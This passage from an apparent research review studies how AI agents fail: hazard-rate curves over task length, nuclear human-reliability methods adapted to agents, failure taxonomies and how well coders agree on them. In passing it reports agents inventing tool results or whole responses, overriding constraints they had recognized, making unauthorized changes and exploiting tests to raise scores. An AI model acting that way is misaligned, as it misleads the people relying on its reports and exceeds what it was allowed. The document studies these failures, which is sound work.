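Here s sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. The hazard rate falls if κ is below 1, stays constant if κ equals 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Every model had a κ below 1. It was mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the most capable models and about 0.37 for people. Larger models failed less often overall, but their κ was no closer to the human value.

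In February, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. Ord was persuaded because every model's shape parameter fell on the same side of 1. The better fit alone would have been weak evidence, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

### What the shape does to high reliability

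Suppose that an agent and a person both have a 50% horizon of 60 minutes. The time at which a Weibull curve reaches success rate p is

t_p = 60 × (ln p / ln 0.5)^(1/κ) minutes

| Shape κ | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a four-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant rate) | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 6% |
| 0.6 (typical agent, according to Ord) | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 20% |
| 0.37 (people) | 3 minutes | 0.04 seconds | 31% |

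A lower shape improves results on long tasks but worsens them on short ones. For a company that can accept one failure in a hundred, the longest usable task is about a minute in the first row and about three seconds in the second. At the seven-month doubling time METR reported in 2025, the 99% horizon would take 3.6 years to reach an hour in the first row and almost six years in the second.

The smallest numbers are implausible, since people can clearly do some things reliably for longer than 0.04 seconds. They show how inaccurate a curve fitted around 50% can be at 99%. In Hamilton's comparison, METR's own curve and the Weibull curve fitted about equally well, each doing better on seven models. Yet Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and concludes that such horizons are "deeply uncertain".

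A company that needs a 99% success rate should test the agent on the tasks it will do. The company would need about 300 runs without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is at least 99% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%). For 99.9%, it would need about 3,000.

### Easy tasks, hard tasks and a misleading curve

The falling failure rate may not describe any single run. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a constant 90% chance of getting through each hour without failing, and half are hard, with a constant 30% chance.

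| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average | Apparent chance of failing in the latest hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 9% | 45% | 25% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 3% | 38% | 16% |

The last column falls steeply even though every task has a constant failure rate. At longer task lengths, more of the successes come from easy tasks, so the average failure rate appears to fall with time.

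Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, November 2026) shows that a mixture of tasks with constant rates can produce any Weibull curve with a shape below 1, and also METR's type of curve unless it is unusually steep. Suitable mixtures of tasks with rising rates produce exactly the same curves, so more data of the same kind, however precise, wouldn't distinguish between the two. When Zhao simulated tasks that had constant rates but differed in difficulty, the fitted shape was 0.53, lower than Hamilton's estimates for the best agents.

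Whether to restart an agent depends on why its failure rate appears to fall. Restarting always loses the time already spent, but it makes the remaining work riskier only if the rate really falls within a run, not if the agent has simply reached the second hour of an easy task.

### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs provide information that the curve does not. If the agent in the example above attempts every one-hour task twice, both attempts succeed on 81% of the easy tasks and 9% of the hard ones, an average of 45%. This equals the success rate for single attempts at two-hour tasks, because with a constant failure rate two separate hours are as risky as two consecutive ones.

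If the failure rate fell during a task, the second consecutive hour would be safer than a fresh first hour, so single attempts would succeed more than 45% of the time on two-hour tasks and drop to 45% only on longer ones. If the rate rose, they would drop to 45% before two hours. An analyst can therefore test whether the rate changes by finding the task length at which single attempts succeed as often as both attempts in a pair did on one-hour tasks, then checking whether that length is more or less than two hours. In Zhao's model, if the hazard within each task has Weibull shape k, that length is 2^(1/k) times the original.

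Zhao applied this to METR's two public sets of runs and found no model for which the 95% interval indicated a falling rate. In the older set, the intervals for the five strongest models all indicated a rising rate, even when the analysis used only pairs of runs launched at different times. For GPT-5, the estimate of 1/k was 0.30, so two attempts at 60-minute tasks both succeeded about as often as a single attempt at a 74-minute task.

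The newer set is less clear. Nine of its ten strongest models also seemed to have rising rates in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only tasks that people had actually been timed on and left out those with estimated times. The conclusion also depends on several assumptions:

- Two runs of a task are independent once its difficulty is fixed. If a server problem affects both, they agree too often, which makes a constant rate look like a rising one.
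- Long tasks have the same spread of difficulty per minute as short ones.
- METR's choice of which runs to repeat or discard had nothing to do with how they turned out.
- The success curve has the form that METR uses.
- A two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for another hour.

The last assumption matters most for anyone designing a harness. METR's data don't include the same task at two lengths, so a "rising rate" might only mean that long tasks are disproportionately hard from the start. Zhao proposes testing agents repeatedly on longer and longer portions of the same task.

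Some experiments come close to this. For example, Sinha and colleagues found self-conditioning, a failure rate that rises within a task, in models that answered without reasoning.

Another option is to record when each run fails. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted a psychological test in which children can eat one marshmallow now or wait for two. In 84,540 runs with eight older or smaller models, an agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or hold out for a larger one. Agents took the small reward at the first step in about 6% of runs and eventually took it in roughly one in six, so the average chance at each later step was only about 0.6%. But the runs combined different models, personas and instructions, and the combinations most likely to take the small reward would drop out first. Recording when runs fail therefore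 doesn't remove the mixture problem unless the analyst also compares runs with the same model, persona and instructions.

### Nominal errors and multipliers

Human reliability analysis estimates how likely a person is to get a particular task wrong. Engineers need these estimates for fault trees that include operators, but they can't measure error rates by repeatedly putting control-room crews through real reactor accidents. Instead, they start from a typical error probability and adjust it for the conditions.

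In SPAR-H, a method that the nuclear industry uses widely, the formula is

HEP = NHEP × PSF₁ × PSF₂ × … × PSF₈

The human error probability (HEP) is a nominal probability (NHEP) multiplied by performance shaping factors (PSFs), such as stress. The NHEP is 0.01 for diagnosing a problem and 0.001 for carrying out an action, and each PSF equals 1 under normal conditions. For an operator diagnosing a fault under high stress (×2) with barely enough time (×10), the HEP is 0.01 × 2 × 10 = 0.2.

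If the operator is also inexperienced (×10), the formula gives 2, which isn't a probability. When three or more factors are unfavorable, SPAR-H therefore uses

HEP = NHEP × C / [NHEP × (C − 1) + 1]

where C is the product of the factors. With C = 200 this gives 0.67. The correction amounts to multiplying the odds of an error, not its probability, by C. Bogdanov and colleagues used a regression with the same structure, in which each experimental condition multiplies the odds that the agent gives in at the next step. The arithmetic of human reliability analysis therefore transfers to agents easily, but the numbers don't.

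Some of those numbers are weakly supported even for people. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* was written because the method's main documents didn't clearly explain where the multipliers came from. Most of them come from an older method called THERP. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *TEAM-SimHRA*, add that fixed multipliers can't represent conditions that change and interact during an accident, or crew members who convince one another of a wrong diagnosis. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators held to a wrong diagnosis for nearly 138 minutes.

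The newer IDHEAS-ECA method, published by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, calculates the error probability from specific cognitive failure modes and the surrounding conditions. It groups human work into detection, understanding, decision-making, action execution and coordination between teams. The first four closely match the functions that Ezell and colleagues use for agents, so an analyst applying the method to agents would have the same difficulty telling them apart in a log.

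### Which factors have a counterpart in agents

Researchers have measured several conditions that affect agents, though rarely with human reliability analysis in mind. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models with reworded instructions, altered tool formats and deliberate tool failures. Their results and those of earlier experiments fill in part of the SPAR-H list:

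| SPAR-H factor | Nearest counterpart in an agent | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | how long the model may reason | large for GPT-OSS-120B on the ARC puzzles |
| Stress | none | none |
| Complexity | number of dependent steps; length of the input | often large, but very different between models |
| Experience and training | none for practice on the job, since the weights stay fixed | none |
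| Procedures | wording of the prompt | differs substantially between models |
| Ergonomics | format and reliability of tools | small for most models in Rabanser and colleagues' tests |
| Fitness for duty | none for fatigue; errors left in the history are a loose parallel | large in some models without reasoning |
| Work processes | checks and handoffs in the harness | no general figure |

Input length is one of the best-studied conditions. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that longer inputs reduced the performance of five models by 13.9% to 85%, even when the models could find all the relevant information. That range is too wide for a single multiplier. In *AgentLongBench* (2026), Grok-4.1 scored above 50 with histories of 2 million tokens, while the open-weight models' scores had fallen almost to zero by 1 million.

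A condition's effect can also change with the length of the job, so that no fixed multiplier describes it. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) describes tests of agents on jobs of 2 to 32 steps, in which each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36%. Padding the input lowered success at every length but left that rate of decline about the same, which is roughly how a SPAR-H factor should behave. Shortening the input made the decline steeper, at about 50% per doubling, so the penalty for shortening grew with the number of steps.

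Stress is the clearest example of a human factor with no counterpart in a model. Describing an emergency in a prompt may change the model's response, but the only difference is the prompt's wording. Bogdanov and colleagues found that telling a model to play a child rather than an older person greatly changed the reasons it gave for taking the reward. Letting agents see what others had chosen also changed their reasons, but had almost no effect on how often they took the reward.

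The eight factors on the human list also omit conditions that matter for agents. In the renamed-account run, an analyst could rate the procedures as poor, but no factor covers the administrator's login.

Multipliers substitute for data that engineers can't collect about people. A developer can run an agent hundreds of times under the actual conditions and count the failures, which is usually better than multiplying general estimates. The list of factors can still help developers choose which conditions to vary in those tests.

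### Reliability growth and new versions

Software teams fix faults as they find them, so failures should become rarer. In one of the simplest models of this reliability growth, a program starts with N faults, each of which causes failures at the same rate φ. After i repairs the program's failure rate is

φ × (N − i)

A program with 20 faults that each cause one failure per 1,000 hours starts at 20 failures per 1,000 hours and falls to 5 after 15 repairs. A manager can fit the model to the failures so far and estimate how much more testing the program needs. The estimate assumes that each repair removes one fault and adds none, and that people keep using the program in the same way.

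Comparing failure counts also requires a measure of use. Pan and colleagues analyzed failures reported by companies testing self-driving cars in California between December 2017 and November 2019, where a failure was a disengagement, meaning that a car left autonomous mode. Waymo reported 224 disengagements and Zoox 58, but Waymo's cars had driven so much further that their rate per mile was about a seventh of Zoox's. Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month and Pony AI's by about 14%. Waymo's fell by 2% a month, which was too little to distinguish from no change, and Zoox's was flat.

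Pan and colleagues found no comparable public record for deployed agents. Without one, a rise in incident reports could simply mean that more people are using agents.

Pan and colleagues propose comparing an agent's failure rate before and after each repair, including retraining. The comparison works well for a narrow change to the harness while the model stays the same. Adding a limit on waiting, for example, removes one cause of failure and leaves most of the others unchanged, much as the growth model assumes.

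Changing an agent's model is more like replacing a machine than repairing it. The new model can behave differently on every task, including those the old one handled well. OpenAI, for example, judged GPT-6.1 Astra worse than its predecessor at staying within scope. The old failure counts are then little help in estimating how many faults remain, so developers have to start a new series. Rerunning a fixed set of tasks on each version shows whether the new model is better on those tasks, but it can't replace months of data from actual use. If the model changes every few months, developers may never have a series long enough to estimate a low failure rate.

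Agents that modify themselves make this worse, because the system under test keeps changing. Pan and colleagues propose treating each lasting self-modification as a new version that needs independent tests, and requiring a person to confirm the consequential ones. They warn that a higher score may come from exploiting the test.

### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

Rabanser and colleagues take their goals from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries but leave those industries' classes of failure behind. They don't ask whether an agent made a slip or had a faulty component. Their twelve measures describe how its results vary over many runs, in four dimensions:

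| Dimension | Question | Examples of what they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when it repeats a task? | success or failure, the actions taken, the cost |
| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | match between confidence and success rate |
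| Safety | How often does it break a constraint, and how badly? | unauthorized changes, wrong refunds |

The 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They attempted 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, five times each. Over those two years the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability score improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

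Consistency was the main weakness. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency score is (2p − 1)². Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the measure is meant to be independent of ability. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

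Most models performed well with the tool faults and changed formats, and worse with reworded instructions. The robustness score is the success rate under the changed condition divided by the normal success rate, whereas a multiplier in human reliability analysis applies to the error probability. An agent that drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75, as does one that drops from 20% to 15%, but the first fails twice as often as before and the second about 6% more often. The ratio of failure rates is more informative for a company that needs failures to be rare.

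Newer models' confidence matched their average success rate better than older models' did. On the GAIA benchmark, however, it was no better for predicting which tasks they would get right. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but a person can't use that confidence to tell which answers to check.

The newest models also broke fewer constraints, and serious violations were rare. The most common were wrong charges or refunds. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because an average would hide the catastrophic damage done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

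The study used one harness per benchmark, and a language model judged the safety violations, so another setup could give different results. The study also dropped 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because of errors such as wrong answer keys, which make a rightly confident agent look overconfident.

The four dimensions don't depend on a theory of what goes on inside an agent, so they avoid most of the disputes about intention and hidden faults. They are also less useful for deciding what to fix. A low consistency score could come from a vague instruction, an unreliable website or a model that sometimes skips a step, and an engineer would have to read the failed runs to find out which.

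## Categories built from agent records, and whether coders agree

Several research groups have built taxonomies by reading failed agent runs and naming the problems that recur, without borrowing categories from psychology or control theory. These categories fit agent errors closely because they come from agent runs, but coders may still disagree about how to apply them, and newer models may fail differently.

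### Reading runs and naming what recurs

MAST is the best-known of these schemes. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, built it from 150 trajectories of multi-agent systems. Expert annotators labelled the failures in each run, compared their labels and revised the definitions through rounds of discussion. A language model then applied the finished categories to the full dataset, which covers seven frameworks. The paper's percentages are shares of all failure labels.

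| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | repeats a step (15.7%), doesn't know when to stop (12.4%), disobeys the task specification (11.8%), loses conversation history (2.8%), disobeys its role (1.5%) |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) | acts against its own reasoning (13.2%), drifts from the task (7.4%), fails to ask for clarification (6.8%), restarts the conversation (2.2%), ignores another agent's input (1.9%), withholds information (0.8%) |
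| Task verification (23.5%) | verifies incorrectly (9.1%), verifies incompletely or not at all (8.2%), stops too early (6.2%) |

A coder can see most of the failure modes in the record, but the group names suggest causes that the modes don't establish. An agent can repeat a step in a well-designed system, and it can act against its own reasoning when working alone. The group totals are therefore poor evidence about whether to redesign the system or how the agents work together.

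*Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces AgentErrorTaxonomy, which sorts errors by the part of the agent they affect: memory, reflection, planning, action or system. A reflection error might be a wrong estimate of progress, and a system error might be a failed tool or a limit on the number of steps. The dataset has 200 annotated failures, with 100 from simulated household tasks, 50 from web shopping and 50 from general assistant tasks. The division is open to the same objection as Ezell and colleagues' four functions, because one model often does both the planning and the reflecting.

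Zhu and colleagues also used the scheme to repair runs. Their debugging system looks for errors at each step, picks the one that led to the failure, and gives the agent corrective feedback. *AgentDebug*, the conference version of the paper, reports that this feedback raised task success by 26% in relative terms, which would take an agent from 50% to 63%. Few taxonomies come with evidence that they help fix failures. However, the gain may come more from finding the right step than from naming the kind of error.

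*TRACE*, by Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, is the largest of these studies. It covers about 10,000 trajectories from four benchmarks and seven models, ranging from GPT-5.4 Mini to a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It divides failures into action–plan failures, monitoring failures and failures to evaluate the outcome. It links each type to skills such as state-tracking, self-correction and adherence to policy, and finds that some patterns recur across benchmarks and model families. These links could help a developer choose what to train. But "poor state-tracking" may be little more than another name for losing track of the state, unless a separate test of that skill predicts the failures.

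*Failure Modes in LLM Agents for Safety-Critical Procedural Control* describes a narrower experiment, in which language models shut down and restarted a simulated nuclear reactor. The procedure had 26 steps and 66 control actions, and the researchers ran it 100 times with a single agent and 100 times with a team of a leader, a planner and an executor. Completion was 66.12% with the single agent and 78.46% with the team.

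The researchers compared annotated runs and defined three failure modes: context overwriting, verification omission and rejection deadlock. They found that each mechanism in the team reduced some failures but introduced others that the single agent never had. Rejection deadlock, for instance, presumably requires one agent that can reject another's proposal. A manager who saw only the 12-point gain wouldn't know to add a rule for breaking these deadlocks.

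Some lists of agent failure modes aren't based on agent records. Vinay (2025) drew the 15 modes in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* from published research and cites the matching MAST mode for several of them, such as loss of context. The overlap between the two lists is therefore not independent confirmation.

### Old distinctions and new ones

Many of the categories built from agent records resemble those in James Reason's work on human error or in dependability engineering. The matches below are approximate. The last row includes a category from the *TRAIL* taxonomy (2025), which classifies invented tool outputs as hallucinations.

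| Borrowed distinction | MAST | AgentErrorTaxonomy | Other record-based schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake: the plan is wrong | drifts from the task, in part | inefficient plan, ignored constraint | action–plan failure (TRACE) |
| Slip: the action departs from the plan | acts against its own reasoning | misaligned action, wrong parameter | action–plan failure (TRACE) |
| Lapse: something is forgotten | loses conversation history | retrieval failure | no clear match |
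| Omitted check | verifies incompletely or not at all | no clear match | verification omission (reactor study) |
| Misread feedback (STPA) | verifies incorrectly, in part | misread outcome, misjudged progress | monitoring failure (TRACE) |
| Poor crew coordination (HFACS) | withholds information, ignores input | no clear match | rejection deadlock (reactor study) |
| External fault (dependability theory) | no clear match | tool failure, environment error | no clear match |
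| No close ancestor | no clear match | hallucinated memory | invented tool output (TRAIL), context overwriting (reactor study) |

The clearest new category is invented tool results. A technician who records a test that never happened usually knows it didn't happen, so Reason would call this a violation. An analyst often can't tell whether an agent has anything like that knowledge. Coders don't need to settle this to use the new category, because they only have to compare the claimed result with the record of tool calls. The remedy is for the harness to make the same comparison.

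Context overwriting loosely resembles the way new information can interfere with a person's older memories, and the way one part of a program can overwrite another's data. But when newer text replaces an instruction in an agent's input, the agent may have no other memory to consult, and the new text can look valid. A harness that stores the instruction separately can restore it, but reminding the agent to be careful won't.

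MAST lacks categories for some failures that the older schemes cover. It has no obvious place for the content-filter crashes in Who&When, which dependability engineers would record as external faults. Wang and colleagues compared MAST's 14 failure modes with their own framework and found none that concerns recovery from effects on outside services. If an agent pays an invoice twice after a restart, the nearest label is "repeats a step", which doesn't record that money was sent twice.

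AgentErrorTaxonomy fits the renamed-account run fairly well. The renaming fits "ignored constraint", although the analysts had to supply the constraint. The message to Mike Chen fits "wrong parameter", which covers taking the right action on the wrong object. Hollnagel's basic phenotypes have no category for that error. Missing the header counts as misreading an outcome, and the 81 turns of waiting count as misjudging progress. MAST's "repeats a step" also describes the waiting, but it would apply equally to an agent that sent the same message 81 times.

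### What kappa corrects

Suppose two coders go through 100 failed runs and decide whether each contains an incorrect verification:

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 12 | 3 |
| First coder: no | 3 | 82 |

They match on 94 runs, so the observed agreement p_o is 0.94. Each coder answers "yes" 15% of the time. If they did so at random, they would both answer "yes" in 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of runs and both answer "no" in 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25%. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is therefore 0.745, and

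κ = (0.94 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.76

The coders achieved about three-quarters of the possible agreement beyond chance, which is what κ measures. If the second coder had answered "no" for every run without reading anything, the two would still have agreed on 85% of runs, but κ would be 0.

These figures are close to the actual ones for MAST's model annotator, which matched the experts with 94% accuracy and a κ of 0.77. The κ is more informative because most failure modes are absent from most runs, so much of a coder's accuracy comes from correctly marking modes absent.

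Comparing raw agreement percentages across different tasks can also mislead. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applies MAST to newer agents and reports 87.5% exact agreement on the primary label. Choosing the same mode out of 14 is much harder than matching on a yes-or-no question, so this figure does not necessarily show weaker agreement than 94% does. If chance agreement were 20%, 87.5% would correspond to a κ of 0.84.

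### Discussion, drafts and strangers

The annotators reached a κ of 0.88 for MAST after discussing their differences and revising the definitions. That is a sensible way to write a taxonomy, and the result shows that people who have worked together can apply it consistently, but an engineer at another company might not do so from the written definitions alone. Coders who talk through hard cases tend to develop shared habits, such as always labeling a missed test as "verifies incompletely", and may not write all of them down.

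Two other studies addressed easier questions. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LongDS-Bench*, checked whether people and a model judge agreed on whether an agent's answer was right. *Verifying the Verifiers* concerns whether a failure came from the agent or from a defect in the task. The table shows their results beside those for MAST and for Zhao and colleagues' command-line runs.

| Question | Who labeled | Conditions | κ |
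|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer right? (*LongDS-Bench*) | people and a model | blind audit | 0.86 |
| Agent's fault or task defect? (*Verifying the Verifiers*) | people | 158 cases | above 0.84 |
| Which MAST modes apply? | three annotators | after discussion, 15 trajectories | 0.88 |
| Which MAST modes apply? | a model and experts | model applied the finished definitions | 0.77 |
| When did the run go wrong? (Zhao and colleagues) | two reviewers | same model-written draft | at least 0.94 |
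| What was the root cause? (Zhao and colleagues) | two reviewers | same model-written draft | 0.83 |

The last column doesn't give a reliable ranking of the schemes. The MAST annotators had the benefit of discussion, so their result doesn't show that MAST's 14 modes are easier to apply than the plain question of whether an answer is right. A fair comparison would have the same newcomers apply several schemes to the same failed runs without conferring.

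There seems to be no figure for how often coders agree when they apply HFACS or ODC to agent failures. Agreement on aircraft accidents wouldn't show that coders would agree on agent failures, because HFACS coders usually work from an investigator's finished account, and an agent's trajectory comes without one. In ODC, the programmer who fixes a defect normally chooses its type alone, so agreement isn't tested unless a second person codes the same defect. For agent bugs, the coders would first have to agree on what the fix should be.

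### Naming the agent and the step

In a related test, a person or a model has to name the agent responsible for a failed run and the decisive step. When researchers introduced Who&When in 2025, their best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

Naming the agent at fault is easier than identifying the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the same agent may act many times in a run, so a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent. If one agent takes half the turns, guessing its name will often work. Identifying the step is also more useful, because a developer has to know what to change.

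Methods for locating the labeled step have improved a lot on short runs. Bi and colleagues located it in up to 77.78% of the 126 CaptainAgent runs in Who&When, which average about nine steps, but in at most 34% of the 58 longer runs, which average about 52. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), every method tested was much less accurate at identifying steps than at identifying agents. On a different set of coding, mathematics and agent tasks, the method in *ASCon* (2026) identified the correct agent 81.58% of the time and the correct step 63.90% of the time.

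*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, November 2026) reduces the computation needed to find the decisive step. Its program starts from the final result and works backward, following handoffs between agents and any numbers, identifiers or phrases that recur. It then gives a model detailed records of the steps linked this way and a brief overview of the rest, and the model identifies the decisive step in a single call.

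Luo and colleagues compared their method with ten earlier ones on Who&When and on LongRCA, a set of 1,140 runs averaging 156 steps. In the four main comparisons, it was 1.84 to 3.26 percentage points more accurate than the best alternative and used 66% to 90% fewer tokens. Bi and colleagues' method was not among the ten, so the two sets of results don't show which method is better. The models received the correct answer to each Who&When task, which a developer investigating a real failure may not have.

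All these scores assume that each run has one right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) tested that assumption by having three experts label 289 runs independently. Each expert could mark any number of steps as causing the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. These shares imply that when one expert marked a step, a given colleague had only about a 48% chance of marking it too.

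The analysts disagreed partly because they had different ideas of a good plan. In one example, an analyst who expected the agents to search the web first would blame an early decision to write code, while another would accept that decision and blame a later step. Both judgments fit the record, because the specification didn't define how the agents should do the work.

Models are better at diagnosing agent failures than Who&When suggested, according to In and colleagues. They asked each model for several diagnoses, ranked the steps by how often the model named them, and compared that ranking with the experts'. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on the shorter runs and 0.44 on the longer ones, against 0.31 and 0.13 for random rankings. The models clearly did better than chance, but the results for long runs don't support the further claim that earlier poor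 scores came from biased evaluation rather than from any limits of the models. Combining different companies' models helped more than sampling one model repeatedly.

When experts disagree about which step caused a failure, some answers can still be better than others. Researchers could correct each candidate step, rerun the agents many times from there and see which correction helps most. This would test a claim about cause, whereas agreement among most experts can only make the claim more plausible. It would take far more work than labeling, though, and two corrections might work equally well.

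Missing evidence probably adds to the disagreement. Chen, Wang and colleagues point out in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that existing benchmarks record what agents wrote but omit the inputs and context that developers use when debugging.

### Easy labels and useful ones

Categories close to the visible symptom should be easier to agree on. The cleanest evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, where the same two reviewers, looking at the same runs, agreed more closely on when a run went wrong than on why. Models had similar trouble in *MAESTRO* (2026), where several model judges disagreed about the detailed causes of failure despite being given the same final responses and correct answers.

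The drawback is that a symptom can have several causes, as "incorrect verification" did in the 95-run study. Coders might all agree that an agent skipped a test and still not know whether to rewrite its instructions, repair its tools or retrain its model.

Better questions can reduce disagreement between coders. *AgentRx* (2026) gives each category a checklist of yes-or-no questions that a model judge must answer before choosing a label. For invented or altered information, the judge has to point to the exact claim. For a request the agent couldn't fulfill, it has to check whether any available tool could have done the job. Because the questions concern particular evidence, two coders who disagree can at least find out which answer they dispute. Microsoft developed the scheme and tested it on 115 annotated failures.

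Comparing runs also helps coders identify causes. In the cockpit tests, Yuan and colleagues separate "inconsistent execution" from "missing critical procedural steps", a label they use only if the model never performs or mentions the step in any run of that type of scenario. A coder looking at one run would see the same omission in both cases and have to guess which label applies. Developers can therefore often learn more about the causes of agent errors by collecting more runs than by asking coders to interpret each run more boldly.

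### Whether the categories age

A scheme built from agent records can reflect the particular weaknesses of the models and harnesses that produced them. If the next generation of agents stops making a certain error, the category for it is no longer needed, and errors that nobody saw in the old runs will have no category.

Some of the failures that MAST describes are still common. In *Ask Your Advisor*, verification problems remained frequent on software repairs in every setup tested. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies MAST to runs of three newer models and reports that incorrect verification was far more common in failed runs than in successful ones. But the shares it lists for individual failure modes are the same as MAST's, so they can't show whether the mix of failures has changed.

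Agents still invent results. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, includes a case in which Gemini 3 Flash made no tool calls and fabricated its entire response. Other cases suggest categories that older schemes lack. Some agents recognized a constraint, then found reasons to proceed anyway. Claude Opus asked for information already in its input, the reverse of MAST's "fails to ask for clarification". These examples come from a review of 25 cases, so they show that such failures happen but not how often. A test about declining to act is also more likely than most to expose an agent that asks too many questions.

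Other errors seem to become more common in longer tasks. *LongDS-Bench* contains data-analysis sessions averaging 33 requests, in which later requests depend on earlier results. For example, a user may ask about scores as they stood 12 requests ago, before a penalty was added. The best of five models from 2026 answered 48.45% of requests correctly on average, and accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenths of a session. Between 52% and 69% of the failures were long-horizon errors, mostly earlier errors carried forward or use of the wrong version of the analysis. MAST's closest mode is "loses conversation history", but an agent can have the whole history and still pick the wrong version. The benchmark's designers set out to provoke long-horizon errors, so their share would be lower in ordinary work.

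Changing an agent system's design can matter as much as changing its model. "Ignores another agent's input" made up 1.9% of MAST's labels, but it was prominent in *Ask Your Advisor* when something outside the agent decided when it should consult a stronger model. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers teams whose members keep private information instead of sharing a workspace. Two of its new categories concern how agents find out what others can do. It also drops three MAST modes, including "repeats a step", on the grounds that they presuppose a shared process. That seems hasty, since the agent in the renamed-account run repeated itself 81 times without any teammates.

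None of this evidence directly measures whether a category has shrunk since 2025. The closest is the cockpit comparison, in which stronger models skipped far fewer steps without explanation, but it compares models tested at the same time. To measure a change over time, researchers would need to give old and new models the same tasks and harness, then have coders label the runs without knowing which model produced them.

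They would also need to report failures per run, not just each category's share of failures. Suppose that in 100 runs an old model makes 20 formatting errors and 10 verification errors, while a new one makes 5 formatting errors and 10 verification errors. Verification's share of failures doubles from 33% to 67%, although the number of verification errors per run hasn't changed.

The blame labels can become outdated, as can the categories. As agents get better at repairing their early mistakes, a diagnostic tool trained to find the first mistake could direct developers to errors that no longer cause failures. To avoid this in their own dataset, Bi and colleagues took successful runs and inserted errors that made them fail, so they know where each failure began. But the inserted errors may not resemble the ones new models make on their own.
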